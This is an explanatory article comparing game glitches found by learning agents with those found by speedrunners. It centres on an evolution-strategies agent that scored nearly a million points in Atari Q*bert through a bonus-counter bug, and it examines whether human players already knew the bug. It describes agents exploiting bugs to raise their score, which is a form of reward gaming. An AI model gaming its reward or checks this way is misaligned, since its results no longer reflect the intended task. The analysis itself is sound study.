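# Game glitches found by learning agents compared with those found by human speedrunners

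## What counts as a glitch, and who looks for them?

Some people look for programming errors in video games as a hobby. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, have collected such errors for decades and use them to pass through walls, skip levels or jump straight to the closing credits. Programs that learn to play by trial and error also find them. Well-documented cases include a bug in the arcade game Q*bert that let a program pile up points, and a physics error that let the characters in a hide-and-seek game built by the AI company OpenAI ride on top of boxes. Players had already spent years with some of the games that researchers gave to such programs, so it is possible to ask which of the programs' finds were new, which players already knew, and what players have found that no program has.

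### Glitches, exploits and clever play

A glitch is behaviour that a game's programmers did not intend and that comes from an error in the code or the simulated physics. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) sorts 237 glitches from four early Mario games by the programming weakness behind each. It traces the wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) to a small error in how the game handles walls. In each frame, about a sixtieth of a second, the game moves Mario according to his speed without checking for walls, then pushes him back out if he has ended up inside one. The jump button works only if there is a block directly under Mario's feet. When he runs into a wall, one foot can sink slightly into the brickwork before the game pushes him out, and the brick beneath it then counts as ground. Pressing the button at that moment makes him jump again in mid-air.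 Forward and colleagues inferred such causes from what happens on the screen, without reading the games' source code.

An exploit is the use of a glitch, by a player on purpose or by a program through training, to gain points, time or access. For example, Mario bouncing off a wall by accident is a glitch, and a speedrunner exploits it by repeating the bounce in every run to reach a ledge sooner. Whether players consider this cheating depends a good deal on who else is in the game. Backus (2025) interviewed six players for *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, and they objected to exploits mainly when these spoiled someone else's match.

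Clever play can look like an exploit without being one. In Atari's 1976 game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. If the player clears a tunnel through the wall, the ball can get behind it and keep scoring as it bounces between the back boundary and the rear bricks. In 2015 Google DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that received only the screen image, the available actions and the score. DQN learned to dig this tunnel at one end of the wall, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, counted the tunnel among DQN's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies".

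The tunnel is an intended strategy that DQN worked out on its own, so it does not count as a glitch. In the manual for the arcade machine, Atari explained the move, called it a "breakout" and pointed out how many points it brings. The designers also prepared for it by making the paddle shrink to half its width once the ball gets through. DQN played the later home version, for the Atari 2600 console, but the principle is the same there. *JAXtari* (2026), a modifiable set of Atari games for training programs, includes breaking through the wall in its description of how Breakout works.

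Some strategies fall between the two because the designers did not plan them but they rely on rules working as written. The programmer 0xabad1dea (2018), in a guide for newcomers to speedrunning, gives the example of the death warp, in which a player lets the character die because the game will revive it closer to the goal. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes another from The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, where the hero moves faster backwards than forwards, so runners cross much of the game moving backwards.

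The line between a glitch and intended behavior is not sharp. Forward and colleagues had to create a class for "correct but surprising behavior", which covered 14 of their 237 cases, including a way to collect endless coins in Super Mario 64. According to 0xabad1dea, there is no objective definition of a glitch, and each game's community decides by consensus what counts. Runners of Pokémon Red and Blue changed their ruling on one disputed trick several times. They also allow a trick that skips a large part of the plot in runs that are supposed to be glitch-free, reasoning that it follows from the intended rules. An argument about whether an agent "really" found a glitch can therefore be about the definition of the word, so it helps to ask first what went wrong in the code.

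### Speedrunners and glitch hunters

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game, or a defined part of it, as fast as possible. The hobby took shape in the 1990s. Its main website, speedrun.com, has over 5.4 million runs from 2.4 million registered users, according to *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025).

Runners compete in categories, each with its own rules. "Any%" means reaching the end by any route, usually with glitches allowed. "100%" requires all or most of a game's optional goals, and "glitchless" bans whatever the community defines as a glitch. When 0xabad1dea wrote the guide, the any% record for Ocarina of Time was 17 minutes, while the 100% record was just under four hours.

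A glitch hunter looks for glitches, usually on behalf of a speedrunning community. Some work from a theory of what the programmers may have overlooked. MUGG, who opened the forum thread *Your glitch discoveries*, recommends making two things happen at once, such as dying while pausing or picking up an item while walking through a door, because programmers often handle each event correctly but not the combination. Many contributors to the thread found their glitches by chance, in casual play or while trying to save a fraction of a second on a jump.

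Much of this work uses an emulator, software that imitates a console. TASVideos, the site that hosts the thread, describes the emulator's two most important features: save states, which store the exact condition of the game so that the player can return to it after a mistake, and frame advance, which moves the game forward one frame at a time. A person can use these to assemble a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), a list of button presses that the emulator plays back automatically. TAS makers also watch values in the console's memory that ordinary players never see, such as the character's exact speed. These runs compete only with each other, and human runners keep separate leaderboards.

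As Cook and colleagues stress, people make and adjust tool-assisted speedruns by hand. The tools provide precision, not artificial intelligence. Some glitches work only if the player presses a button on one particular frame, which lasts about 17 milliseconds at sixty frames a second. Runners call such an input "frame-perfect". They call a trick "TAS-only" if no human can be expected to manage it reliably, though that judgement often changes. Humans can now perform several Super Mario Bros. tricks that were once considered TAS-only, and the best human time for the game, 4 minutes 54.299 seconds in October 2026, is about two frames slower than the best tool-assisted run under the same timing rules.

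This level of precision also allows arbitrary code execution (ACE), a glitch that makes the console run instructions the player has written into its memory by playing the game. Cook and colleagues mention a tool-assisted run of Super Mario World that does this on the Super Nintendo.

### Learning agents and fuzzers

A learning agent is a program that changes how it plays through training on a reward, a number usually taken from the game score. Its policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. The Breakout set-up in *IxDRL* (2023), a toolkit for analysing trained agents, is typical. The agent observes the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so its policy takes in 28,224 numbers. Its four actions are to do nothing, fire, move right and move left. It receives a positive reward whenever bricks disappear, and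 training runs for two million steps.

The agent's actions are more or less random at first. Training then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to reward become more likely. DQN learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Evolution strategies randomly perturb the policy many times and move it towards the versions that scored best. Nobody tells the agent which behaviour the programmers intended in either case, so if a glitch earns reward, training reinforces it in the same way as a good shot.

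Most such agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a point that lies a hundred steps further off counts for only about 0.37 of a point now. Discounting favours strategies that bring many points quickly, and *Graying the black box* (2016), an analysis of trained DQN agents, gives this as one reason why the Breakout tunnel is so attractive. The agent in that analysis carved its tunnel on the left and kept the ball above the bricks. Later in the game it could get stuck, with the ball tracing a fixed path that hit nothing.

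An agent can dig tunnels without having anything one would call a plan. Researchers showed this with *Toybox* (2019), a set of Atari-style games built for experiments. They gave a trained agent boards on which one column had only one brick left. An agent that understood tunnels should have aimed for that brick, but this one hit the ball to much the same places whatever the board looked like. It finished a column in the centre very quickly and its left-hand neighbour somewhat more slowly, but took about equally long over most of the others. The experiment does not settle what DQN had learned, because it used a different training method.

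A fuzzer is a simpler kind of searcher that feeds varied inputs to software and keeps those that reach new states. It doesn't need to learn a policy. Cook and colleagues built two searchers that illustrate the idea. The first played random button sequences in a training version of the platform game Celeste, choosing a new input only every fifth frame, and scored the results. After a short series of runs, it rediscovered the spike jump, a speedrunners' trick that works because spikes kill the character only when it is moving towards them. The second searched frame by frame for situations it had not yet reached.

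A fuzzer's search produces a recording, which fails as soon as the level changes, whereas a policy can, at least in principle, respond to new situations. But the fuzzer can keep a strange new state that earned no points, while an agent trained on score alone has no reason to return to it. Even so, Forward and colleagues found that glitch hunters rarely use fuzzing.

### Minimising time and maximising score

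Speedrunners and agents trained on score tend to find different glitches, because a speedrunner tries to finish the game quickly, while the agent does best by playing on as long as there are points left to collect.

Forward and colleagues describe a Super Mario World run in which the player SethBling arranged objects on the first level so precisely that the game jumped to its closing credits after 45 seconds, without his completing a level. This glitch is almost ideal for an any% runner, who is racing to the credits, but an agent rewarded for its score would miss nearly all the game's points by using it. The endless coins of Super Mario 64 are ideal for an agent rewarded for collecting coins, though they don't help a runner reach the credits. Discounting does not remove this difference between runners and agents, because it makes the agent hurry towards points, and reaching the end of the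 game is worth nothing to the agent unless it brings points.

Neither aim is universal. Some Super Mario 64 players try to finish levels with as few button presses as possible, and one of their glitches requires Mario to build up speed for twelve hours first. Researchers can reward an agent for whatever they like. Cook and colleagues cite a Pac-Man agent that its makers trained with speedrunning in mind, though they found little similar work, and the hide-and-seek agents had to beat an opponent rather than raise a score. The training set-up also limits agents, which can use only the buttons and timing that their makers give them. An agent that missed a glitch speedrunners prize may have had no incentive to look for it or no way to reach it, so the miss alone is weak evidence about the agent's ability to search.

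### The stages of discovery

"Finding" a glitch can mean triggering it, noticing it, learning to repeat it, explaining it or using it. Suppose that in a platform game the character falls through the floor if the player pauses just as a lift stops. A child triggers this glitch while looking away from the screen. Her brother sees the character drop and notices that something is wrong. After an evening of attempts, he can repeat it at will. A friend who knows some programming explains that unpausing skips one check for solid ground. A speedrunner then uses the glitch to reach a corridor under the floor that bypasses a locked door.

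Real discoveries seldom go so smoothly. One contributor to *Your glitch discoveries* saw a character in Sonic Advance fall to the bottom of the screen and stay there, and still could not reproduce it more than a decade later. MUGG ran into a glitch in Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga during a livestream, did not understand it and dismissed it. When it happened again, MUGG experimented with it and found a way to skip about half the game. Forward and colleagues cite a case where the theory came first. Players believed the "Barrier Skip" in The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker was possible years before someone performed it by accident, and it took further years to reproduce.

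Different people can also carry out different stages. MUGG had known since about 2008 that pausing rapidly in Super Mario Land 2 garbled the map. Another player, Spikeman, later explained that the game was sometimes running the contents of its own memory as instructions. With help from a third player, Masterjun, MUGG turned this into a way to finish the game.

A learning agent goes through the stages in a different order. Its random early play may trigger a glitch, and if the glitch raises its score, training can make the agent repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices. A researcher watching a recording is usually the one who recognises the behaviour as an error and explains it. Simply comparing how many glitches an agent and a glitch hunter have found would be misleading, because the agent may be far ahead at triggering and repeating glitches without having done anything to explain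 them.

A glitch found by an agent is a rediscovery if players had already documented it, and a first find if no earlier human documentation is known. A first find does not prove that no human had ever triggered the glitch, because players document only what they notice and think worth writing down. They may have triggered it many times and ignored it, as MUGG did at first.

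## How did an evolution-strategies agent find the Q*bert point bug?

In early 2018, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter of the University of Freiburg reported in *Back to Basics* that an agent had scored close to a million points in Q*bert without getting past the first round. They found the glitch by accident while testing whether a very simple form of evolution strategies, which dates from the 1970s, could play Atari games as well as a newer and more elaborate form from OpenAI.

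### The game

In Q*bert the player steers a small round creature that hops about a pyramid of cubes. A cube changes colour when the creature lands on it, and the round ends once every cube has the target colour. The Freiburg agents played the Atari 2600 version. According to the online catalogue Arcade History, its pyramid has six rows (21 cubes) instead of the arcade machine's seven. Several enemies roam the pyramid. The important one here is Coily, a purple snake shaped like a spring, which chases the player. The player loses a life by running into Coily or hopping off the edge.

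According to Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1988), a player earns 25 points for each cube, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and a bonus of 3,100 for completing a round. Clearing the first round is therefore worth at least 3,625 points. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) lists scores of 163.9 for random play and 13,455 for a human player.

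### One round of training

The policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine which button it presses for a given set of screen images. Training started from random weights and then repeated the same five steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network, and add a small random number to every weight in every copy.
2. Let each copy play one game.
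3. Rank the copies by score.
4. Throw away all but the best 50, and average the random changes in those 50, counting the higher-ranked copies more heavily.
5. Add this average to the current network.

As a formula, the update is

θ′ = θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

where θ is the list of 1.7 million weights before the update and θ′ the list after it. The random numbers behind the copy that came first are ε₁, those behind the runner-up ε₂, and so on, while σ is a fixed number that sets the size of the changes. The factor for the copy in place i is

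wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) / 47.6

where 47.6 is the sum of the top line over all 50 places, so that the factors add up to 1. The winner gets 8.2% of the total, the copy in tenth place 3.4% and the copy in fiftieth place only 0.02%. Scores affect the update only through the ranking. A copy that wins by 25 points has exactly as much influence as one that wins by a million.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) had introduced OpenAI's method a year earlier. That method also ranks the copies, but it learns from all of them, tries every random change together with its mirror image, and uses a more refined update rule. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left out these three features but kept OpenAI's way of rescaling the signals inside the network, which uses a fixed set of screens from random play. Salimans and colleagues found that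 without this rescaling, the altered copies in some games tended to press one button all the time, whatever was on the screen. That would have ruined the search, because training can only favour behaviour that at least one copy shows.

Evolution strategies also explore differently from most other methods. They randomly change the weights of each copy of the agent, so each copy plays a whole game in a slightly different way. An agent such as DQN instead explores by occasionally taking a random action.

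### The set-up in Freiburg

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight Atari games, running each of the two methods three times per game. Every run used 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current network, and the other 399 played two copies each, for a total of 798.

The agent made one decision every fourth frame, or 15 a second. A game lasted until the agent had lost all its lives or made 25,000 decisions, about 28 minutes of play. DQN's training had instead ended an episode at each lost life. The Freiburg agents also received the game's points unchanged, whereas DQN's training had kept only the sign of each reward, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains. A 3,100-point bonus therefore counted no more for DQN than a single cube. Large rewards matter more when the agent receives the full points. In Space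 Invaders, for example, the best Freiburg agent learned to hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared.

The researchers saved each network after two hours, or after one billion frames if that came sooner. At 60 frames a second, a billion frames amount to about 193 days of continuous play. They then tested the saved and the final networks in 30 games each. These are the results for Q*bert, as the average score and its standard deviation:

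| Place among the three runs | OpenAI's method, early | Canonical method, early | OpenAI's method, final | Canonical method, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,275 ± 0 | 8,000 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 1,400 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 |
| Worst | 1,250 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |

Only one of the six final networks has the enormous score, and none of the early ones comes near it. Up to half a year's worth of play had not been enough to produce a policy that used the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues re-sorted the runs at each stage, so the results don't show how well the successful run was doing at the early test.

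### Two odd ways to score

The canonical method produced two strange ways of playing. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the round. It waits until Coily is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, which earns the agent points. The agent then returns and repeats this until the game ends.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the points for Coily are enough to earn back the lost life. But according to the Parker Brothers manual, players earn extra lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points. A better explanation comes from a player called FujiSkunk, who writes in mckafka99's forum thread *qbert infinite points* (2018) that the game does not count the player's death if Coily jumps after the player at the right moment. It is unclear whether the programmers intended this, so the baiting may be a glitch or just an unforeseen use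 of the rules.

The other solution is plainly a glitch. The agent completes the first round and then hops around seemingly at random. The second round never begins. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million points before the time limit ends the game. To earn as much by luring Coily off the pyramid, the agent would have to do it more than once a second for the full 28 minutes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the platforms blinked, but players later reproduced the blinking on a real console and proposed a cause.

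### Eight games out of thirty

The policy that exploits the bug usually fails to trigger it. It ended 22 of the 30 test games with a low score. A public copy of the code, liorfuks's *meta_pop*, includes advice to rerun the policy until the bug appears.

The published average doesn't show this, but we can work it out using the standard deviation. Suppose eight games scored H points each and the other 22 scored L. The average is then (8H + 22L)/30, and the standard deviation is (H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30), or about 0.442 × (H − L). Setting these equal to the published values of 263,242 and 433,050 gives an H of about 981,000 and an L of about 2,100. In reality the low scores will have varied. If they averaged 5,000, the eight high scores must have averaged about 973,000. Either way, no game scored near 263,242, and in a typical game the record-breaking policy scored far below the human player's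 13,455 points.

The test games differed very little. As Machado and colleagues point out, the Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator that researchers use always gives the same result for the same inputs. The network added no randomness, because it always chose the action it rated highest. The only variation came from a wait of up to 30 steps before the agent took over. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) describes such waits as a way to vary the starting state, but they allow only a small, fixed number of starts.

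For most of the Q*bert policies, even this made no difference. Nine of the twelve in the table each got the same score in all 30 games, presumably by repeating the same game. The final network in the middle row scored almost as uniformly. Scores come in multiples of 25, so its average and standard deviation are possible only if it scored 16,675 points in 28 games and 16,650 in the other two, a difference of one cube.

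Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can do well under these conditions by memorising a sequence of moves. They recommend "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A policy that fails to trigger the bug after a slightly different wait would probably perform badly with sticky actions.

The same brittleness appears in play that doesn't involve glitches. The best Breakout agent from the canonical method dug the same kind of tunnel as DQN, yet it averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, and from some starts it lost quickly. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that OpenAI's version of evolution strategies finds networks that still work after small random changes to their weights. This differs from robustness to changes in the game,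 since each round of training tests hundreds of altered versions of the network on hardly any variations of the game.

### How an accident became a policy

Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* quotes the account Chrabaszcz and colleagues gave The Register. The agent first had to learn, through many small improvements, to almost complete the first round. They suspect that at some point one copy ran into the bug and outscored all the others. Its random changes then got the most weight in the average, which slowly shifted the network so that more and more copies ran into the same bug.

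This is a reconstruction, but the update formula shows how the agent could have learned to use the bug. If a single copy hits the bug by luck, it gets 8.2% of the total weight, so the network moves about 8% of the way towards that copy. This may make the bug slightly more likely in the next round. If ten copies then hit it, they take the top ten places and together hold just over half of the total weight. Their random changes differ in almost everything, so averaging cancels most of the differences and keeps whatever led all ten to the bug.

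No step in this process requires knowing why the score went up. The update uses only a ranking of the scores and the random changes that produced them. The network receives only pictures of the screen, while the error occurs in the console's memory. It can learn to make certain moves in response to certain pictures, and with the right start those moves trigger the bug. If it had learned the actual condition for the bug, it would probably have succeeded in more than eight of 30 games. An experiment like the one with the altered Breakout boards could show which parts of the picture affect its route, and *JAXtari* now includes versions of the game without Coily or without any enemies.

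The agent can also lose the bug after first triggering it by accident. One step of 8% may not be enough for any copy in the next round to hit the bug again, and the copies are then ranked on ordinary play as before. This may have happened in the two canonical runs without the huge score, or those runs may never have triggered the bug.

Each copy plays only one game per round, so a copy that triggers the bug by luck can rank as high as one that triggers it reliably. Reliable copies will rank highest more often, which should favour them in the long run, but after ten hours the policy still failed to trigger the bug in most games.

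Evolution strategies probably helped because they compare whole games. In LS650's thread *ai beats qbert in all new way* (2018), the player Atariboy describes the agent's recorded game, in which it jumps off the bottom row until it has lost three lives, then finishes the first round on its last one. Evolution strategies do not penalise such detours if the final score is high. Discounting does, because with γ at 0.99, a reward 33 seconds away counts for less than 1% of its value. And if training treats every lost life as the end of the game, an agent cannot learn a route that includes three deaths.

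Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggested that the bug would be extremely hard to find with standard reinforcement learning if triggering it really requires wasting lives. They did not know whether it does, since the lost lives might be unrelated to the bug and have persisted in the policy only because they carried no penalty.

### Stuck in Seaquest and Enduro

The same method did poorly in other games. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that shoots at enemies and must surface for air. In most runs, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and fire left and right until the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent kept its car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever it hit a rival. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call both solutions local optima, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score, even though very different policies would score much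 higher.

Seaquest shows the problem. A submarine on its way up is not shooting anything, so it misses out on points before surfacing brings any. A copy that rises only halfway loses those points without getting air, so it falls in the ranking and drops out of the average. A copy would succeed only if one set of random changes made it go all the way up and then back down to fight. In Q*bert, every small improvement earned points, and the network could already almost finish the first round. From there, a single unusual copy could reach the bug and collect the reward in the same game.

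Lehman and colleagues illustrate the same point with artificial landscapes with only two adjustable numbers. In one of them, a strip with no reward separates the starting point from the high scores. Evolution strategies crossed the strip when the random changes were large enough for some samples to land on the far side, but stopped at the edge when the changes were smaller.

One remedy is to reward copies for behaving differently from earlier policies. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difference by comparing the contents of the console's memory throughout each game. Ordinary evolution strategies got stuck in Seaquest at a median of 960 points. When rewarded only for novelty, the agent learned to come up for air in all five runs, but it shot poorly and reached only 1,044.5. When rewarded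 equally for novelty and score, it reached 2,329.7.

In Q*bert the mix raised the median only from 1,075 to 1,400, so most of those runs did not complete the first round. The median of five runs would not show whether a single run had found the bug, but a typical run never reached the place where the Freiburg agent found it.

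## Had human players really missed the Q*bert bug?

When the Freiburg results appeared, journalists presented the bug as one no human had found. The Verge's *A video game-playing AI beat Q\*bert* (2018) said only that nobody seemed to have discovered it before. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* made the claim about both of the agent's tricks, scoring endless points and baiting Coily.

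The claim then entered the research literature through *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms that had surprised their makers. The paper recognised the baiting as a known bug but called the point bug previously unknown, even to the game's original developers after decades of play.

### The wrong programmer

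Lehman, Clune and colleagues cite the Verge article for the remark about the developers. According to the article, the AI researcher Miles Brundage shared the finding on Twitter, and the Wired reporter Tom Simonite asked Warren Davis, who designed the arcade game, whether he had ever come across the bug. Davis replied that it "certainly doesn't look right", but that he had not worked on this version and did not expect the arcade machine to behave the same way. Knight included this disclaimer in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, but the subheading still stated that even the game's creator was unsure what was happening.

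Davis had no particular reason to know about the bug, because the Atari 2600 version is a separate program, which AtariProtos' *Q\*Bert* credits to Dave Hampton, with graphics by Tom Sloper. It lacks some of the arcade game's enemies. Parker Brothers released it in 1983 and Atari reissued it in 1987 with the program unchanged, so players would have had 35 years to find a bug in the cartridge. Hampton would have been the person to ask, but none of the three articles quotes him. Lehman, Clune and colleagues mention that the developers had made a different version, which greatly weakens their remark.

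They also write that the exploit raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. The 24,000 can only have been a record among learning programs. In May 2006, players on AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts, competed for a week on the same cartridge in a contest run by Ze_ro (2006). The lowest score among the 13 players on the final list was 34,400, and three players reached 100,000, where the on-screen counter starts again from zero.

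Ze_ro also listed the top scores from Twin Galaxies, an organisation that keeps video game records. Jonathan Ewing was first with 2,161,000 points and Todd Rogers second with 1,000,050. Rogers's score calls for some caution because a commenter on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) described his record in another Atari game as impossibly fast. The list doesn't show how either player reached his score, but a human had apparently scored twice as much as the agent more than eleven years earlier.

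### What players remembered

Two players on AtariAge thought they had seen the bug before. FujiSkunk wrote in mckafka99's thread that it had happened often enough over the years to be recognisable as an error in the game rather than a console glitch. FujiSkunk would pull on the joystick while the game was still adding up the bonus at the end of a round, hoping to get moving before the next round's enemies arrived. Sometimes Q\*bert then jumped off the bottom of the pyramid, and the next round began in wildly different colours.

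FujiSkunk was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the pyramid when the round ended, and doubted that the number of lives mattered. But FujiSkunk never learned to trigger the bug reliably, always died before they could exploit it, and did not remember noticing any extra points. The other player, Mr SQL, wrote in LS650's thread about seeing the same thing once on a real console, but did not know what had triggered it.

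Mr SQL and FujiSkunk both wrote after the news broke, and a person who has just watched a video of blinking cubes may reshape a vague old memory to match it. Neither pointed to a recording or forum post from before 2018. Mr SQL's single sentence is therefore weak evidence. FujiSkunk's account is stronger because it describes the circumstances, including Coily's role, which the news articles did not mention and which was central to an explanation another player proposed two years later.

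FujiSkunk's episodes don't fully match the agent's game, because they ended with a death and a new round, while the agent kept hopping until the time limit. The missing points are easier to explain, since a player who falls off the pyramid within moments has little time to watch the score.

Supergun, another player, had played the cartridge heavily but did not recognise the bug. Tempest_2084, a Slashdot commenter, wrote that most enthusiasts had played the game "to death" without seeing it.

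### A short pause on a real console

Several players blamed the emulator. Atariboy had seen a game of Battlezone continue after the last life, with an indestructible tank, on another machine that imitates the Atari. R.Cade tried to move after finishing a round of Q\*bert, could not, and also wondered whether the emulator was the cause. According to a forum member called stephena, the researchers' software relied on an old version of the emulator Stella. If the bug existed only in an emulator, FujiSkunk and Mr SQL must have been remembering something else they had seen on their consoles.

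Glen Sampson settled the question within a month, announcing in mckafka99's thread on 28 March 2018 that the bug had been found. A few days later he described how to trigger it and pointed to a video of the trick on a real console. The player follows the agent's route through the first round, pauses for a split second when the round ends, and then moves. After that, Q\*bert can move only within the bottom two rows.

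Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a list of the game's tricks and bugs, explains why the pause matters. If the player copies the agent's moves exactly, on a cartridge or in Stella, the next round does not start at once and Q\*bert can move about the empty pyramid, but then a red Coily appears and the next round begins normally. If the player pauses slightly before the first jump, the pyramid stays empty and the score keeps rising.

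The list also describes how to move around once the bug is running. To climb above the bottom rows, the player has to jump while the cube under Q\*bert is blue. To get out, the player can take a flying disc that is still beside the pyramid at the lower left. The game's discs carry Q\*bert back to the top, but when the player takes this one, a black Coily and garbled graphics also appear there, and the round resets.

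Sampson's video shows that the fault is in the cartridge's own program. Because Sampson started from the agent's route, the video does not show that a player would have found a reliable method unaided.

### Why the round never ends

In July 2020 a player called ChildOfCv worked out a possible cause and posted it in LS650's thread. It depends on the order in which the game stores two things in the console's memory.

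1. The game counts down the end-of-round bonus at memory address $D0, where the dollar sign marks a hexadecimal number. When the count reaches zero, the round is over.
2. Directly before this address, the game keeps a list of horizontal positions that it uses to draw objects on each row of the pyramid. The list starts at the second row, because nothing falls onto the first.
3. Coily moves according to a counter with 14 steps. At step 7 the game chooses the next cube, one row down if Q\*bert is lower on the screen and one row up otherwise. At step 0 it puts Coily there.
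4. The end of a round sets this counter to 32, and Coily cannot move while it is above 14. If Coily's next cube has already been chosen by then, the counter passes 7 a second time before the move takes place. The game moves the target another row towards Q\*bert, so Coily jumps two rows at once.
5. The agent's round ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above. Two rows down from there is row seven, on a pyramid that has only six.
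6. The game stores Coily's horizontal position where the entry for a seventh row would go. That place is $D0. It keeps overwriting the countdown, which therefore never reaches zero.

Players already knew about the double jump that the theory relies on. Coily sometimes advances two squares, typically after the player has caught a green ball, which freezes the enemies for a while, and ChildOfCv traced this to the same counter. The theory also explains why Coily vanishes from the screen but can still be heard. The game plays the sound when it chooses Coily's next move, even when there is nothing to draw. Coily never comes back because the game has no screen height for row seven and so cannot calculate which direction to move him.

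ChildOfCv did not explain why a short pause should decide whether a red Coily appears and ends the bug, and the joystick, which FujiSkunk thought important, plays no part in the theory. The theory is consistent with FujiSkunk's view that Coily must be present and that lives are irrelevant. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had left open whether the three lives that the agent threw away before finishing the round directly caused the bug. If the theory is correct, they did not, though they could still have affected where Coily was at the end.

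ChildOfCv, who had not yet tested the explanation in an emulator that displays the memory, called it "just a theory" and asked for a saved state from a game in which the bug was running. Nobody in the thread supplied one, and no later confirmation is known. A simple test would be to start the bug and check whether the value at $D0 keeps returning to Coily's horizontal position.

### The jump off the top

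Human knowledge of the agent's other trick is much better documented. Players knew by May 2006 at the latest that if Q\*bert jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind, Coily follows and dies, and the player loses no life. The Atari Compendium credits this to Tom E. Swingle and notes that a player can use it to score over 100,000 without leaving the first pyramid.

The trick came up in Ze_ro's contest when a player called supercat asked whether the "top-jumping bug" should be banned, and Ze_ro ruled it off-limits. Three other players then asked what it was. One tried it, lost a life and doubted that it could produce unlimited points anyway. Another player, vdub_bobby, found a description through Google, got the trick to work in an emulator and wondered how the game's testers could have missed it. Rom Hunter, one of the contest's three top scorers, had not known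 the trick either, but confirmed that it worked and was worth 500 points each time.

This episode is also a reason not to read too much into the silence of experienced players in 2018. Good players had never heard of the top jump, even though someone had described it online and it was useful enough to ruin a contest. A rarer bug that usually killed the player could easily have been known only to the few people who had run into it.

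The agent used a variant of the bug, at a spot where players had not recorded it. According to the Atari Compendium, the agent jumps off to the left from the block to the left of the top one. The Compendium lists this variant separately and credits it to the Freiburg researchers. But it has the same effect as the one players had found, which suggests a single error in the code, so Lehman, Clune and colleagues had good reason to call it a known bug.

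Both the BBC and Knight repeated the Freiburg paper's mistaken claim that the agent loses a life and earns it back. According to the Atari Compendium, the player doesn't lose a life in either version of the trick. Lehman, Clune and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, give the corrected account.

Players have recorded several other ways to cheat in the same cartridge. These are the ones that affect play:

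| Glitch | Effect | Record by human players | Freiburg agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump off the top with Coily close behind | 500 points, no life lost | Ze_ro's contest, 2006 | Found a variant on the left |
| Jump onto a disc just as Coily touches Q\*bert | Death animation, but sometimes no life lost | supercat in Ze_ro's contest, 2006 | Not reported |
| Jump towards an enemy as it jumps towards Q\*bert | The two pass through each other | Slashdot, 2018; Atari Compendium | Not reported |
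| Lure Coily to the top, then zigzag down across the gap in the pyramid | Coily sometimes jumps to its death | FujiSkunk, 2018 | Not reported |
| Finish the first round with Coily nearby, pause, then move | Endless bonus points | Two recollections and Sampson's video, 2018 | Found without human help |

Tempest_2084 was surprised that the agent had not learned to jump through enemies. The commenter explained that enemies in this version disappear from one cube and reappear on the next, so Q\*bert can get past them with a well-timed jump. According to the Atari Compendium, it becomes difficult to die with practice. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues described only the two most striking strategies, so an agent could have occasionally jumped through an enemy without anyone pointing it out.

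### Who got how far

FujiSkunk probably triggered the point bug, and certainly noticed that something was wrong, but could not repeat it at will. The agent used the bug to score in 8 of its 30 test games, and the Freiburg researchers noticed the error when they looked at those games. Sampson worked out how a person could trigger it on purpose, and ChildOfCv proposed an explanation that still needs testing.

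The point bug counts as a first find because no record of it from before February 2018 is known. The BBC's stronger claim, that no human had ever uncovered it, is probably false if uncovering a bug means running into it and recognising it as a bug.

The agent may have got further than FujiSkunk in using the bug because their goals differed. FujiSkunk wanted to start the next round quickly and ignored the score, whereas the agent was trained only to raise its score. Players who did want unlimited points had little need for a second method, because the top jump already provided them and, FujiSkunk reported, worked every time.

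## How did the hide-and-seek agents learn to surf boxes?

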